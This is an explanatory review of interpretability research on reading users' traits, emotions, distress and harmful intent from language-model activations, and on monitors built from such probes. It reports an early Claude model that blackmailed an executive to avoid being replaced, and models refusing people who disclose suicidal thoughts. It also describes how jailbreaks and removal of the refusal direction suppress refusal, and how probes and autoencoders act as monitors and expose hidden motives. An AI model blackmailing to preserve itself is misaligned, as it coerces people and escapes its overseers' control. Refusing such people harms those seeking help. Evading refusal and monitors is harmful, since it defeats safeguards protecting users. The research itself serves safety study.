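To test whether a decoder could be used to steer the model, Choi and colleagues adjusted the model's activations in 20 small steps, each of which made the decoder more likely to give a chosen answer, such as "Lebanon" instead of "Switzerland". They then let the model reply from the altered activations. A decoder that read only one middle layer read the activations about as well as one that read every layer, but only the all-layer decoder steered the model reliably. Steering with the single-layer decoder changed that decoder's answer to the new country but changed the model's replies much less.

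Choi and colleagues do not establish why, but a likely reason is that the model has copies of the information at other layers. Kwon later found a similar gap between reading information from a model and using it to steer the model.

In a further test, Transluce traced, without using the decoder, which neurons led the model to assume that a user was from France, India or South Korea, and found sets of 8 to 26 neurons. Making these neurons fire more strongly made the model more likely to name the country. The decoder's answer shifted in the same direction, although it had not been trained on such interventions. This is probably the best evidence in the study that the decoder reads something the model uses.

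### If the attribute were "dangerous"

None of the attributes in these tests concerned what the user meant to do. If one did, it would matter far more whether the model's belief was true. In the earlier case of a crime novelist whom the model mistakes for a poisoner, a perfectly consistent decoder would report "dangerous", accurately describing the model's false belief about the novelist. If a real poisoner fooled the model with a story about writing a novel, the same decoder would report "harmless".

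Whether this is a fault depends on what the decoder is used for. A developer who wants to know why the chatbot refused to help the novelist needs to know what the model believed, even if it was wrong. But a company deciding whether to call the police needs to know whether the user is actually dangerous, and a better decoder won't help with that if the model is wrong.

It's also unclear what the equivalent of the driver's license question would be. A good follow-up must depend on the belief without changing it, and a question about weapons or a woman's address would itself make the user look more suspicious. Refusal is an obvious sign to look for, but it also depends on the request. (Later work, *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), holds the request fixed and changes the inferred intent.)

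Beliefs unrelated to the user's intent can also affect a model's suspicion. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that some models are less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they infer that the user is a particular, well-known AI researcher. The effect varied by model and by researcher. Tools such as Claude Code put the user's email address in the model's context, and some models can identify authors by their writing style, so an impostor might receive the same leniency.

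### Decoders that can be checked, and descriptions nobody asked for

A decoder's answer is hard to check because nobody can see which part of the activations produced it. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting a bottleneck between the model and the decoder. An encoder compares each activation with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and passes on only the 16 strongest. The decoder receives these concepts and the question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its choice of concepts can't depend on what is asked.

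The two parts first learn together by predicting the next words of web pages from Llama's activations. The decoder then trains on Transluce's user data, excluding gender and age. It eventually did about as well on those two attributes as a LatentQA decoder with access to the full activations.

Llama's refusals of harmful requests usually cited the user's safety. But when Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, its answers mentioned legal liability about half the time. They used the concepts to check this surprising result. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the strongest concepts included legal contexts and responsibility.

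That is some support, but the description also covered full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active in many texts. The question also invites an answer about self-interest. In another experiment, on prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions, Huang and colleagues found that results depended on how the question was phrased. They tried three phrasings and kept the best for each method and type of trick.

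Decoders also answer only what somebody thinks to ask. This remains true of activation oracles, which Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built by training LatentQA decoders on a wider range of tasks. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders work without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text. They measured success as

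fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8. Both parts of the autoencoder are first trained on summaries in which Claude guesses what a model would be thinking about as it reads a text. Without this step, some early runs produced gibberish from which the activations could still be reconstructed well.

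The resulting descriptions mention user traits that can be inferred from context, such as gender or occupation. While testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release, Anthropic found that an early version sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation involving suicide and self-harm, it replied in Russian, and the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The references to Russian began before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They later found faulty training data with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language.

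The descriptions were useful here because they revealed a belief based on spurious cues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence than an answer to a question, since a decoder asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian could guess a plausible answer. When they trained their own question-answering decoders, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about ten percentage points.

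### How far the descriptions can be trusted

Many of the details in these descriptions are false. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims were right 64% of the time about a text's theme, 28% about people or things named in it, and 24% about specific details. These figures cover only claims about the text the model was reading, because there are no known correct answers against which to check claims about what the model was thinking.

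The smaller autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of their claims. In an example from a Qwen autoencoder, the text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gives Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The descriptions still carried information, since a language model that saw only them could answer questions about the source text, such as its topic or sentiment, with 79% to 86% accuracy.

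This pattern of errors is a problem for anyone looking for dangerous users. The most reliable part of a description is its theme, here the harmful topic. The verbalizer tends to invent details, such as that the user is a nurse or has a particular victim in mind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend giving more weight to claims that recur over several neighboring tokens, because these are more likely to be true.

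*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. A false description can therefore get a good reconstruction score, as long as the reconstructor has learned which activations go with it.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that supports this argument. The experimenters trained one autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and started another from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. The second explained almost as much of the variance as the first (68% against 70%), although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. In the normal autoencoder, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% as training improved the reconstruction. Both autoencoders often got the last word of the text right, which may be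 enough for much of the reconstruction.

One remedy is to reward true claims during training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged, but doing it only briefly at the end made them substantially more accurate. The reward can only cover claims that a judge can check against the text, so a claim that the model suspects the user of lying would be neither rewarded nor penalized.

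Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions of a model's activations reveal traits of a writer that the model cannot report itself. They took blog posts by bloggers of known age and English essays by people with nine different native languages, and removed any that gave the answer away. A small model, Qwen3-8B, almost always guessed these traits better from the descriptions of its own activations than from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone. The descriptions therefore reveal information that Qwen fails to report, but someone who only wants to know about the writer would do better to give the text to a stronger model.

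There is also little evidence that the descriptions explain ordinary behavior. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues gave an AI agent a conversation and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change what the model did. The agent predicted no better with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders (which break an activation down into a few labeled features) than it did from reading the conversation alone. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature of the prompt and the behavior, but they explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference. The claim "the model refused because it took the user for a stalker" also links a belief to a behavior, so it would need a separate test.

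The same tools have worked better for exposing models that researchers had trained to hide something. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents with an autoencoder could identify a model's hidden motive without seeing its training data. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so it is better suited to investigating a few conversations than to monitoring all of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run it on every token of a conversation longer than about ten thousand tokens.

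## Reading emotional state: emotion vectors and distress probes

A user in crisis may never mention suicide or violence, but their distress may still show in how they write. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026) is a detailed study of how Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions, published by the company. The study was mainly meant to explain the model's own behavior, but its results also bear on whether a monitor could read a user's emotions from the model's activations.

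### Vectors for 171 emotions

The team began with a list of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The instructions banned the word itself and its synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, dialogue and bodily sensations. The researchers ran the model on the stories, averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story onward, and computed

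vector for an emotion = average activation over its stories − average activation over all emotions

They then removed from each vector the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral conversations, since those directions have little to do with emotion. A reading is a comparison between a vector v and an activation h, for example their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (h·v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

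Here ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the vectors h and v. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, −1 if they point in opposite directions, and 0 if they are perpendicular ("orthogonal").

The vectors responded to emotions that a message only implied. The "afraid" reading was high when a user wrote that someone was breaking into their apartment, and the "sad" reading was high when a user wrote that their dog had died that morning. The vectors differed most in how pleasant the emotions were, and next in how intense they were. Across 45 of the emotions, these differences correlated with human ratings at 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for intensity. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this as a sanity check, because much simpler language models might show the same pattern.

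*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated this part of the study on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model without chat training. Pleasantness correlated with human ratings at 0.72. Intensity correlated at 0.67, but only in late layers and with all 171 emotions included, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated. Claude wrote the stories for this study too, so both results could partly reflect how Claude portrays emotions.

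Emotion is harder to detect in human writing. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) derived emotion directions from artificially rewritten sentences and compared them with eight collections of human-written text in several languages. The average direction for each emotion was similar in both kinds of text, with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.94. But linear probes classified the emotion correctly in only 39% to 47% of the human-written texts on average. A model can therefore have a clear direction for anger even when a particular writer's anger is hard to detect.

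Steering experiments showed that Claude's emotion vectors influence its behavior. When Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of activities, adding the "blissful" vector to an activity's description made Claude choose it more often, and adding "hostile" made Claude choose it less often. In another test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an AI assistant that learned that a company planned to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, while adding "calm" lowered it to zero. These effects concern the emotions of the Assistant, the character the model plays, not the user's.

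### Whose emotion it is

A monitor of users has to keep the two apart. To find out whether the model does, Sofroniew and colleagues generated conversations between a human and an AI, with a randomly chosen emotion for each. They then computed separate vectors for each speaker's emotion on each speaker's words, which gave four kinds:

| | On the user's words | On the Assistant's words |
|---|---|---|
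| User's emotion | present speaker | other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | other speaker | present speaker |

The two kinds of present-speaker vector were very similar, and so were the two kinds of other-speaker vector. But present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly orthogonal. The model thus represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other party's, but it uses the same two representations whether the user or the assistant is speaking. The pattern held when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2".

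Sofroniew and colleagues found no direction that represents "the user is angry" throughout a conversation. To track the user's anger, a monitor would have to use one vector on the user's words and a different one on the Assistant's. The original vectors from the stories mostly resemble the present-speaker vectors, so on the Assistant's words they mainly detect the Assistant's emotion.

The change happens even before the reply begins. The team wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differs from the one a good reply would express, such as a message from a user who isn't worried about weeks of chest pain. They took readings at the end of each message and at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the reply. The correlation between the two sets of readings was only 0.11. The reading at the colon correlated at 0.87 with the emotional tone of the reply, compared with 0.59 for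 the reading at the end of the message. The "loving" reading rose at the colon in all eight cases, whatever the user felt. Someone monitoring users this way who took the reading a few tokens too late would mistake the sympathy in the upcoming reply for information about the user.

The other-speaker vectors seem to affect how the model treats people. Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model as it answered "Hi, Claude." The present-speaker vector for "afraid" made the Assistant sound frightened and ask for help, while the other-speaker vector made it tell the user that they were safe. The other-speaker vector for "angry" made it apologize.

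This is the study's most direct evidence that the model acts on an estimate of the user's emotion. But it comes from a single greeting, and some of the outputs were barely coherent. The other-speaker vectors may also represent the model's reaction, not only the user's emotion. The one for "angry" is most similar to the present-speaker vectors for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", so a high reading might mean the user is angry or the Assistant is about to apologize.

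Readings on the user's own words can mislead too. In one test message, a cheerful user reports taking a painkiller, says the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. When Sofroniew and colleagues changed one digit, so that a safe dose became a life-threatening one, the "terrified" reading rose in the later layers, including on the user's words, though the user was plainly not terrified. They conclude that the reading reflects the model's assessment of the situation. That assessment might be more useful to a safety monitor than the user's mood, but you can't tell from the number alone which of the two it represents.

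Sofroniew and colleagues propose monitoring emotion vectors in deployed models to detect desperation or anger in the model itself, not in its users.

### Passing emotions and lasting states

Claude's emotion vectors track whichever emotion matters for the current words and the next few, unlike a person's sadness after terrible news, which lasts even while they read a cheerful sentence. If a text describes one upset person and one calm one, the readings change as the text refers to each in turn.

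Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier to recognize 15 emotions from dialogues in which a character shows an emotion, hides it or talks about something unrelated. On new dialogues of the same kinds, its accuracy was between 39% and 83%, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents its readings were weak, and the highest ones came from passages with little emotional content. They suspect the classifier had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. The model may store lasting states in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Or it may not need to store them, because attention lets it look back at what the user said earlier.

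A related experiment examined concealed emotions, which matter when a suicidal user insists that everything is fine. The researchers generated dialogues in which a character feels one emotion but displays another, such as an employee who is desperate after losing a promotion but stays calm with a colleague. The resulting vectors responded to phrases such as "I am not angry" when the context suggested anger. They had little in common with the ordinary vectors for the same emotions, so a monitor for sadness could miss sadness that a user denies. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret them as representing the denial of a plausible emotion rather than the hidden emotion itself. These vectors also depend on context that suggests the emotion, which a user who hides their distress well may not provide.

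*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, October 2025) seems at first to contradict the finding that emotion readings are short-lived. Zhang and Zhong gave two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B, single messages expressing one of six emotions or none. They let the models write replies of up to 512 tokens and trained a probe to recover the user's emotion from the activation at any point in the reply. The emotion remained detectable for hundreds of tokens. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded much faster.

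The two results are compatible, because information about an earlier message can persist without the model representing anyone's current emotion. A reply to an angry message about a landlord will probably keep mentioning the landlord, and a reply to a frightened user may be reassuring from start to finish. Zhang and Zhong similarly suggest that chat models stay calming or sympathetic for longer after negative messages. They did not check how well the wording of the reply alone predicts the user's emotion, so the persistence may come largely from the text. Because they tested only one message at a time, their experiment also can't show whether a model still treats a user as distressed five messages later, or notices that the user has calmed down.

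The labels are another weakness. A larger Qwen model sorted the roughly 400,000 texts by emotion and rewrote or invented many of them. Zhang and Zhong print one example in which the message "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" is labeled sadness.

### Following distress turn by turn

Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026) followed distress through whole conversations in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*. They took 472 posts asking for support from five Reddit communities, including forums for mothers, fathers and non-binary people. A language model cut each post into fragments of about 23 words, keeping the original wording. The researchers sent these one at a time to two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, and each model replied before receiving the next fragment, which produced about 6,300 turns. Another language model labeled what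 each reply did, such as giving advice, teaching or expressing empathy.

The researchers estimated distress with linear probes trained on conversations from two other collections, one of emotional-support dialogues and one of ordinary ChatGPT use. A "teacher" language model read each conversation up to a certain point and labeled the user's distress as "none", "mild" or "moderate+". The researchers trained a probe at every layer to predict these labels from the activation at the last token, then averaged the predictions of the three best layers.

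Agreement with the teacher model was fair, with an average F1 score over the three levels of about 0.76 for Llama and 0.70 for OLMo. "None" was the easiest level to identify, with an F1 of about 0.93, followed by "moderate+" at 0.74 and "mild" at 0.61.

Agreement with people was much lower. Human raters had judged the distress in each full post, and the probe's reading matched their rating in 57% of turns. Weighted kappa was 0.28, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the errors overestimated distress. Among turns from posts that people had rated "none", the probe gave "none" for only 17.6% and "mild" for 55.4%. The remaining 27% must have been "moderate+", the highest level, so a service that acted only on that level would still respond to more than a quarter of these turns.

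The comparison puts the probe at a slight disadvantage because a fragment can sound more upset than the full post, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Star and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's tendency to overestimate distress. That bias could also come from the teacher's labels, or from distribution shift, since the probe was trained on complete messages from other settings and then tested on fragments of Reddit posts.

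The probe's readings can be odd. In one conversation, a 16-year-old boy asks for help and calls himself stupid, and the probe reads "moderate+". The reading falls to "mild" when he reveals that his girlfriend is pregnant and that he is very stressed, then returns to "moderate+" when he writes that he wants to do his best as a husband and father.

Star and colleagues warn that the probe captures the model's interpretation of the user's distress, not the user's actual mental state, and that nobody should treat it as a clinical assessment. They say agreement with human raters is the wrong test because they want to know what the model represents. Transluce's researchers drew the same distinction between a revealed belief and the truth, but Star and colleagues had less evidence than they did of what the model believed. Star and colleagues did not compare the probe with a text-only classifier or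 use it to steer the model, so it may simply have learned to imitate the teacher's judgments.

The replies varied with the distress readings. Llama taught the user something, such as a fact or a skill, in 35.8% of replies when the reading was "none" and in 8.3% when it was "moderate+". OLMo also taught less at higher readings, and both models expressed more empathy and referred users to outside help more often. If a model overestimates distress and responds to its own estimate, people who want practical information may get comfort instead. However, upset people may write about problems that call for less teaching, and Star and colleagues describe the pattern only as a correlation.

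### Distress, anger and danger

Distress is suffering, anger is an emotion that usually has a target, and danger is the chance of future harm. Each can occur without the others. The user whose dog has died is distressed but probably in no danger. The user with a burglar at the door is frightened because somebody else is dangerous. In one of Anthropic's test messages, an employee wants to scream because a coworker took credit for their work, which is ordinary anger. By contrast, a stalker may ask politely for a woman's address, and a fraudster may be cheerful.

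An emotion reading is poor evidence of intent to harm others, although anger at a named person could make a later request for that person's address more worrying.

Distress has a closer connection to self-harm, and a distress signal could reasonably influence how a chatbot replies. It might prompt the model to ask whether the user is safe, mention a helpline or slow down before answering a literal question. These steps cost little if the user turns out to be fine, so even a biased probe could be useful. (Legal rules on emotion recognition may also apply to such readings, and they come up later.)

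A distress signal is much less useful for predicting whether a person will attempt suicide. A user with low distress can still be in danger, like the cheerful user who has taken an overdose. High distress is common among people who will never hurt themselves, and because far more people talk about suicide than attempt it, most alarms would be false even with a much better probe. A sudden rise above a user's usual level might be more informative than the level itself, because a constant upward bias would cancel out, but none of these studies tested this.

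Probes trained specifically on self-harm don't solve the problem. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, trained linear probes on four small models to separate social media posts about self-harm from other posts. The best probes had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.97 on one dataset, but only 0.70 to 0.82 on another, which had more figurative language. On the second dataset, the false alarms were mostly mental health advocacy, posts with content warnings and descriptions of someone else's crisis, so the probes were evidently detecting the topic, at least in part. They also missed posts that described self-harm in metaphors. The labels describe the posts, not what happened to their writers, so even a perfect score would not show that a probe can predict suicide attempts.

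*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an analysis of models trained to detect suicidal thoughts, suggests that even these models don't always form clear internal representations of psychological risk factors.

Confusing distress with danger can also hurt the people a monitor is supposed to protect. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) found signs that when models refuse to engage with people who disclose suicidal thoughts, the cause is the same internal direction that makes them refuse harmful requests.

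## Judging the request: harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Chat models refuse some requests, and researchers at first often treated the internal signal for refusal as a signal for harm. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found the refusal signal by taking a difference of means, a method that Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, write as

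direction = normalize(average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts)

Normalizing scales the vector to length 1. Arditi and colleagues took the activations just after the user's message, before the reply begins. When they removed this direction, models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, models refused harmless ones. (The word "single" turned out to be too strong, since Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several independent refusal directions.)

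A model might refuse a request without representing it as harmful, or represent it as harmful and answer anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) looked for both cases in three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families.

### Two positions in the prompt

Chat software marks the end of each user message with a few special tokens. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that models refused far fewer harmful requests when Zhao and colleagues deleted these closing tokens. This suggested that the decision to refuse forms partly at the closing tokens, after the model has read the request. The researchers therefore compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt.

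To find out what each position represents, the researchers defined two clusters of activations, one from harmful requests that the model refused and one from harmless requests that it answered. They then took the requests the model got wrong, meaning harmful ones it answered and harmless ones it refused, and checked which cluster their activations were closer to.

At the last token of the instruction, requests grouped by whether they were harmful, even when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. A few tokens later, at the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model answered or refused them. Claude's emotion readings also changed between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply.

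The clusters alone don't prove that there are two signals. As *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* points out, the model might still be judging harm at the end of the prompt and misjudging exactly the requests it mishandles.

### Steering the model's judgment

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt, both as differences of means. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Steering with either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the directions do different things.

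To separate the harmfulness signal from the refusal signal, the researchers appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to each request, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". A model that judges a request harmful must give the agreeable answer, "Certainly", so steering toward harmfulness and steering toward refusal should have opposite effects.

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
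|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The "Certainly" for the cake is the strongest evidence in the study, because a vector that only pushed the model toward refusing would not produce it. The evidence about the refusal direction is harder to interpret. The "No" for the cake might mean that the model's judgment was unchanged, or only that the vector makes negative words more likely. The "No" for the bomb suggests the second explanation, because it's hard to see why steering toward refusal would make a bomb seem safe. A reader raised a similar concern when the researchers posted their work on the forum LessWrong. The researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words of refusal that depend on the context.

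### Recognizing harm and complying anyway

A model might answer a harmful request because it doesn't represent the request as harmful, or because it does but still doesn't refuse. These results make it possible to distinguish the two cases. Zhao and colleagues found the second in some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The refusal signal was low for jailbreaks overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of them. The harmfulness signal also changed little when the researchers retrained models to accept harmful instructions.

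Latent Guard is a detector built on the harmfulness signal. On jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, it reached 75% accuracy with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content. But Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found the opposite on plainly worded prompts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Latent Guard detected 57.6% of the harmful ones and Llama Guard 3 detected 93.2%. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Llorente-Saguer worked mainly with models of around a billion parameters. The internal signal may be most useful when a prompt's wording causes an external classifier to miss the harm.

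Other researchers have found the same gap between recognizing harm and refusing. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe at layer 20 already indicated danger for 62 of 200 harmful prompts that the model still answered harmfully. Liu, He and colleagues studied seven open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026). Their probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with up to 99% accuracy before the model wrote anything, even when it went on to comply. Disguising the harmful prompts reduced refusals by 41% but the performance of middle-layer probes by only 6%.

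Liu and colleagues say this does not mean the model "understands" malicious intent. Their caution is justified, because the 99% may mostly reflect topic and vocabulary. The probes' harmful training examples were captions of sexual images, and the harmless ones were descriptions of scenes at home. Liu and colleagues matched the structure of the two kinds of text but did not report a text baseline trained on the same examples. In one of the Qwen models, the probes worked well from the first layer onward. Kwon got a similar result, a perfect score even in an early layer, in a control experiment where the wording deliberately gave away the answer. On a broader collection that included tweets and harmful instructions, the detector's AUC was only 0.60 to 0.78, depending on the model.

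Models also sometimes fail to recognize harm in the prompt. Chua and colleagues compared three kinds of jailbreak and found that one suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal high, while the other two suppressed the harmfulness signal. In one of those two, the model complied even though the refusal signal was high, so neither signal is enough to predict whether a model will comply. Signs of harmfulness reappeared once the model began to write its answer, though more weakly for one kind of jailbreak. A monitor that reads only the prompt would therefore miss some harmful requests that it could catch if it also read the first few words of the reply.

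Chua and colleagues then trained models so that the two signals rise together on harmful requests. This cut the average success rate of jailbreaks to less than a quarter of its original level in both main models. The training also rewarded explicit refusals, which may explain part of the drop.

The gap may exist partly because models learn about harm and learn to refuse at different stages. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared checkpoints from OLMo-3's training. The model's representation of moral content was almost complete before chat training, while the refusal direction had only a weak precursor (a cosine similarity of 0.155). Removing the refusal direction reduced refusals from 25% to zero but barely affected the model's moral judgments. OLMo-3's refusals depended on a narrow harm signal and drew little on the rest of what it represented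 about right and wrong. Llama's refusals seemed to draw on broader moral content, so this may not hold for every model.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a further separation, between producing harmful answers and recognizing harmful requests. Deleting the weights most responsible for harmful answers sharply reduced such answers, but the model could still largely detect harmful requests and explain why they were harmful.

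### The same gap for harmless intentions

Kwon's birdhouse experiment showed a similar gap where nobody means any harm. The probe perfectly distinguished senders who wanted appreciation from those who wanted criticism in all six models, which come from four families. The models differed in how often they gave people who wanted appreciation a reply without unrequested feedback:

| Model | Without steering | With steering |
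|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 93% | 96% |

For the last three models, the uncertainty ranges with and without steering overlap. Two versions that had not had chat training also represented the intent, with a probe accuracy of 0.99. Kwon concludes that models acquire this distinction during their original training on text.

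The senders in that test stated what they wanted, so Kwon also tried messages that only implied it. One sender says the object is a birthday present for their mother, which suggests they want appreciation. Another says it is going in their portfolio, which suggests they want criticism. The probes scored 0.87 to 0.95, against 0.65 for word counts. The words were more revealing here than in the first test, but they don't explain the whole result.

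Telling the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model what the sender wanted raised its success rate from 65% to 93%. Asking it to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered the rate to 45%, apparently because this prompted the model to offer help. Steering also had side effects. When Kwon applied the same vector to requests for criticism, the share answered with criticism fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model and from 80% to 12% in another.

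Kwon also studied messages about a difficulty, whose senders wanted either sympathy or a solution. Probes read this intent less well, scoring 0.71 to 0.86 against 0.57 for word counts, and steering worked no better than adding random vectors. The evidence that models represent what a sender wants is therefore stronger than the evidence that researchers can make models act on it. It's also unclear how well the finding extends to malicious users, because Kwon's senders had no reason to hide what they wanted.

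### One kind of harm or fifty-five

Harmful requests range from racial hatred to job scams, and Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe on Llama 3.1 8B for each of 55 kinds of harm. The probes were so similar that, in all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared size of their weights. Steering along this shared direction cut the success rate of one jailbreak method from 94% to 50%.

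The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same collections, but only 65% on prompts from new ones. Some of their highest-scoring words were "say", "top" and "stopped", which have nothing to do with harm. Each probe learned from only ten harmful prompts and ten harmless ones. The harmless prompts all came from a collection called Alpaca, so the shared direction may partly reflect how prompts differ from Alpaca's rather than whether they are harmful.

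Llorente-Saguer found that every prompt in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, ended in a full stop, while almost none of the Alpaca prompts ended in punctuation. A classifier that used only the final punctuation mark could separate the two sets with an AUC above 0.99.

After removing the punctuation, Llorente-Saguer still found a harm direction in 12 small models, with an average AUC of 0.982. The direction also distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones that looked similar on the surface, so it wasn't just detecting alarming words. The signal was about equally strong in models whose refusal direction others had already removed, which supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that harmfulness and refusal are separate.

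However, Llorente-Saguer got two harm directions about 73 degrees apart from the same layer by changing how the activations were collected across tokens. Both separated harmful from harmless requests well. The small cosine similarity that Zhao and colleagues found in Llama 2 is therefore weak evidence for two distinct concepts, and their case depends mostly on the steering experiment with the appended question. Llorente-Saguer's result also means that a probe for harm may not find the feature that the model uses.

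### A toxicologist, a novelist and a poisoner

All these harmfulness probes were trained on labeled texts. Llorente-Saguer's title refers to "harmful intent", but the harmful examples come from lists of requests compiled to test models. The people who wrote those requests probably had no wish to carry them out.

Suppose three people ask a chat model, "Which poisons would a routine autopsy miss?" A toxicologist wants to improve a laboratory's tests, a novelist needs a plot, and a poisoner wants to kill a relative. If each sends only this question, with the same settings, the model receives identical tokens and computes identical activations, so a harmfulness probe must give all three requests the same score.

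When everyone sends the same question, the monitor will flag either everybody or nobody, whatever the threshold. If 1,000 people send it and two of them are poisoners, flagging everybody catches both poisoners along with 998 harmless people. The sensitivity and the false-positive rate are both 100%, and the precision is 0.2%. A better probe wouldn't help, because the input doesn't contain the information about who is dangerous.

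The score could still be a sensible reading of the question. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) rates the intent of a user's latest message as definitely benign, unclear, or definitely malicious. The poison question belongs in the unclear level, which covers messages that may seem benign but have malicious uses. Zhao and colleagues' appended question, whether the prompt could cause harm, also has the answer yes for all three askers, because a detailed reply would be equally useful to the poisoner whoever had asked for it.

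The scores can differ once the askers explain themselves. If the poisoner adds that a relative's death has to look natural, the harmfulness reading should rise, because the text now describes a plan to kill. If the toxicologist mentions the laboratory or the novelist mentions a chapter, the reading may fall. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports a similar shift in Qwen3-8B. Harmful questions sent alone had activations close to those for other malicious requests, but adding stored personal memories about the user moved the activations toward those for benign requests. The questions were just as harmful as before, so the added information made the reading less accurate.

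A lower score for the novelist could mean that the model has inferred a harmless purpose, or only that words about fiction lower the score. To tell these apart, researchers have to vary the user's intent while keeping the request fixed, as later work on a separate user-intent direction does. If the poisoner copies the novelist's message word for word, the two scores will again be identical.

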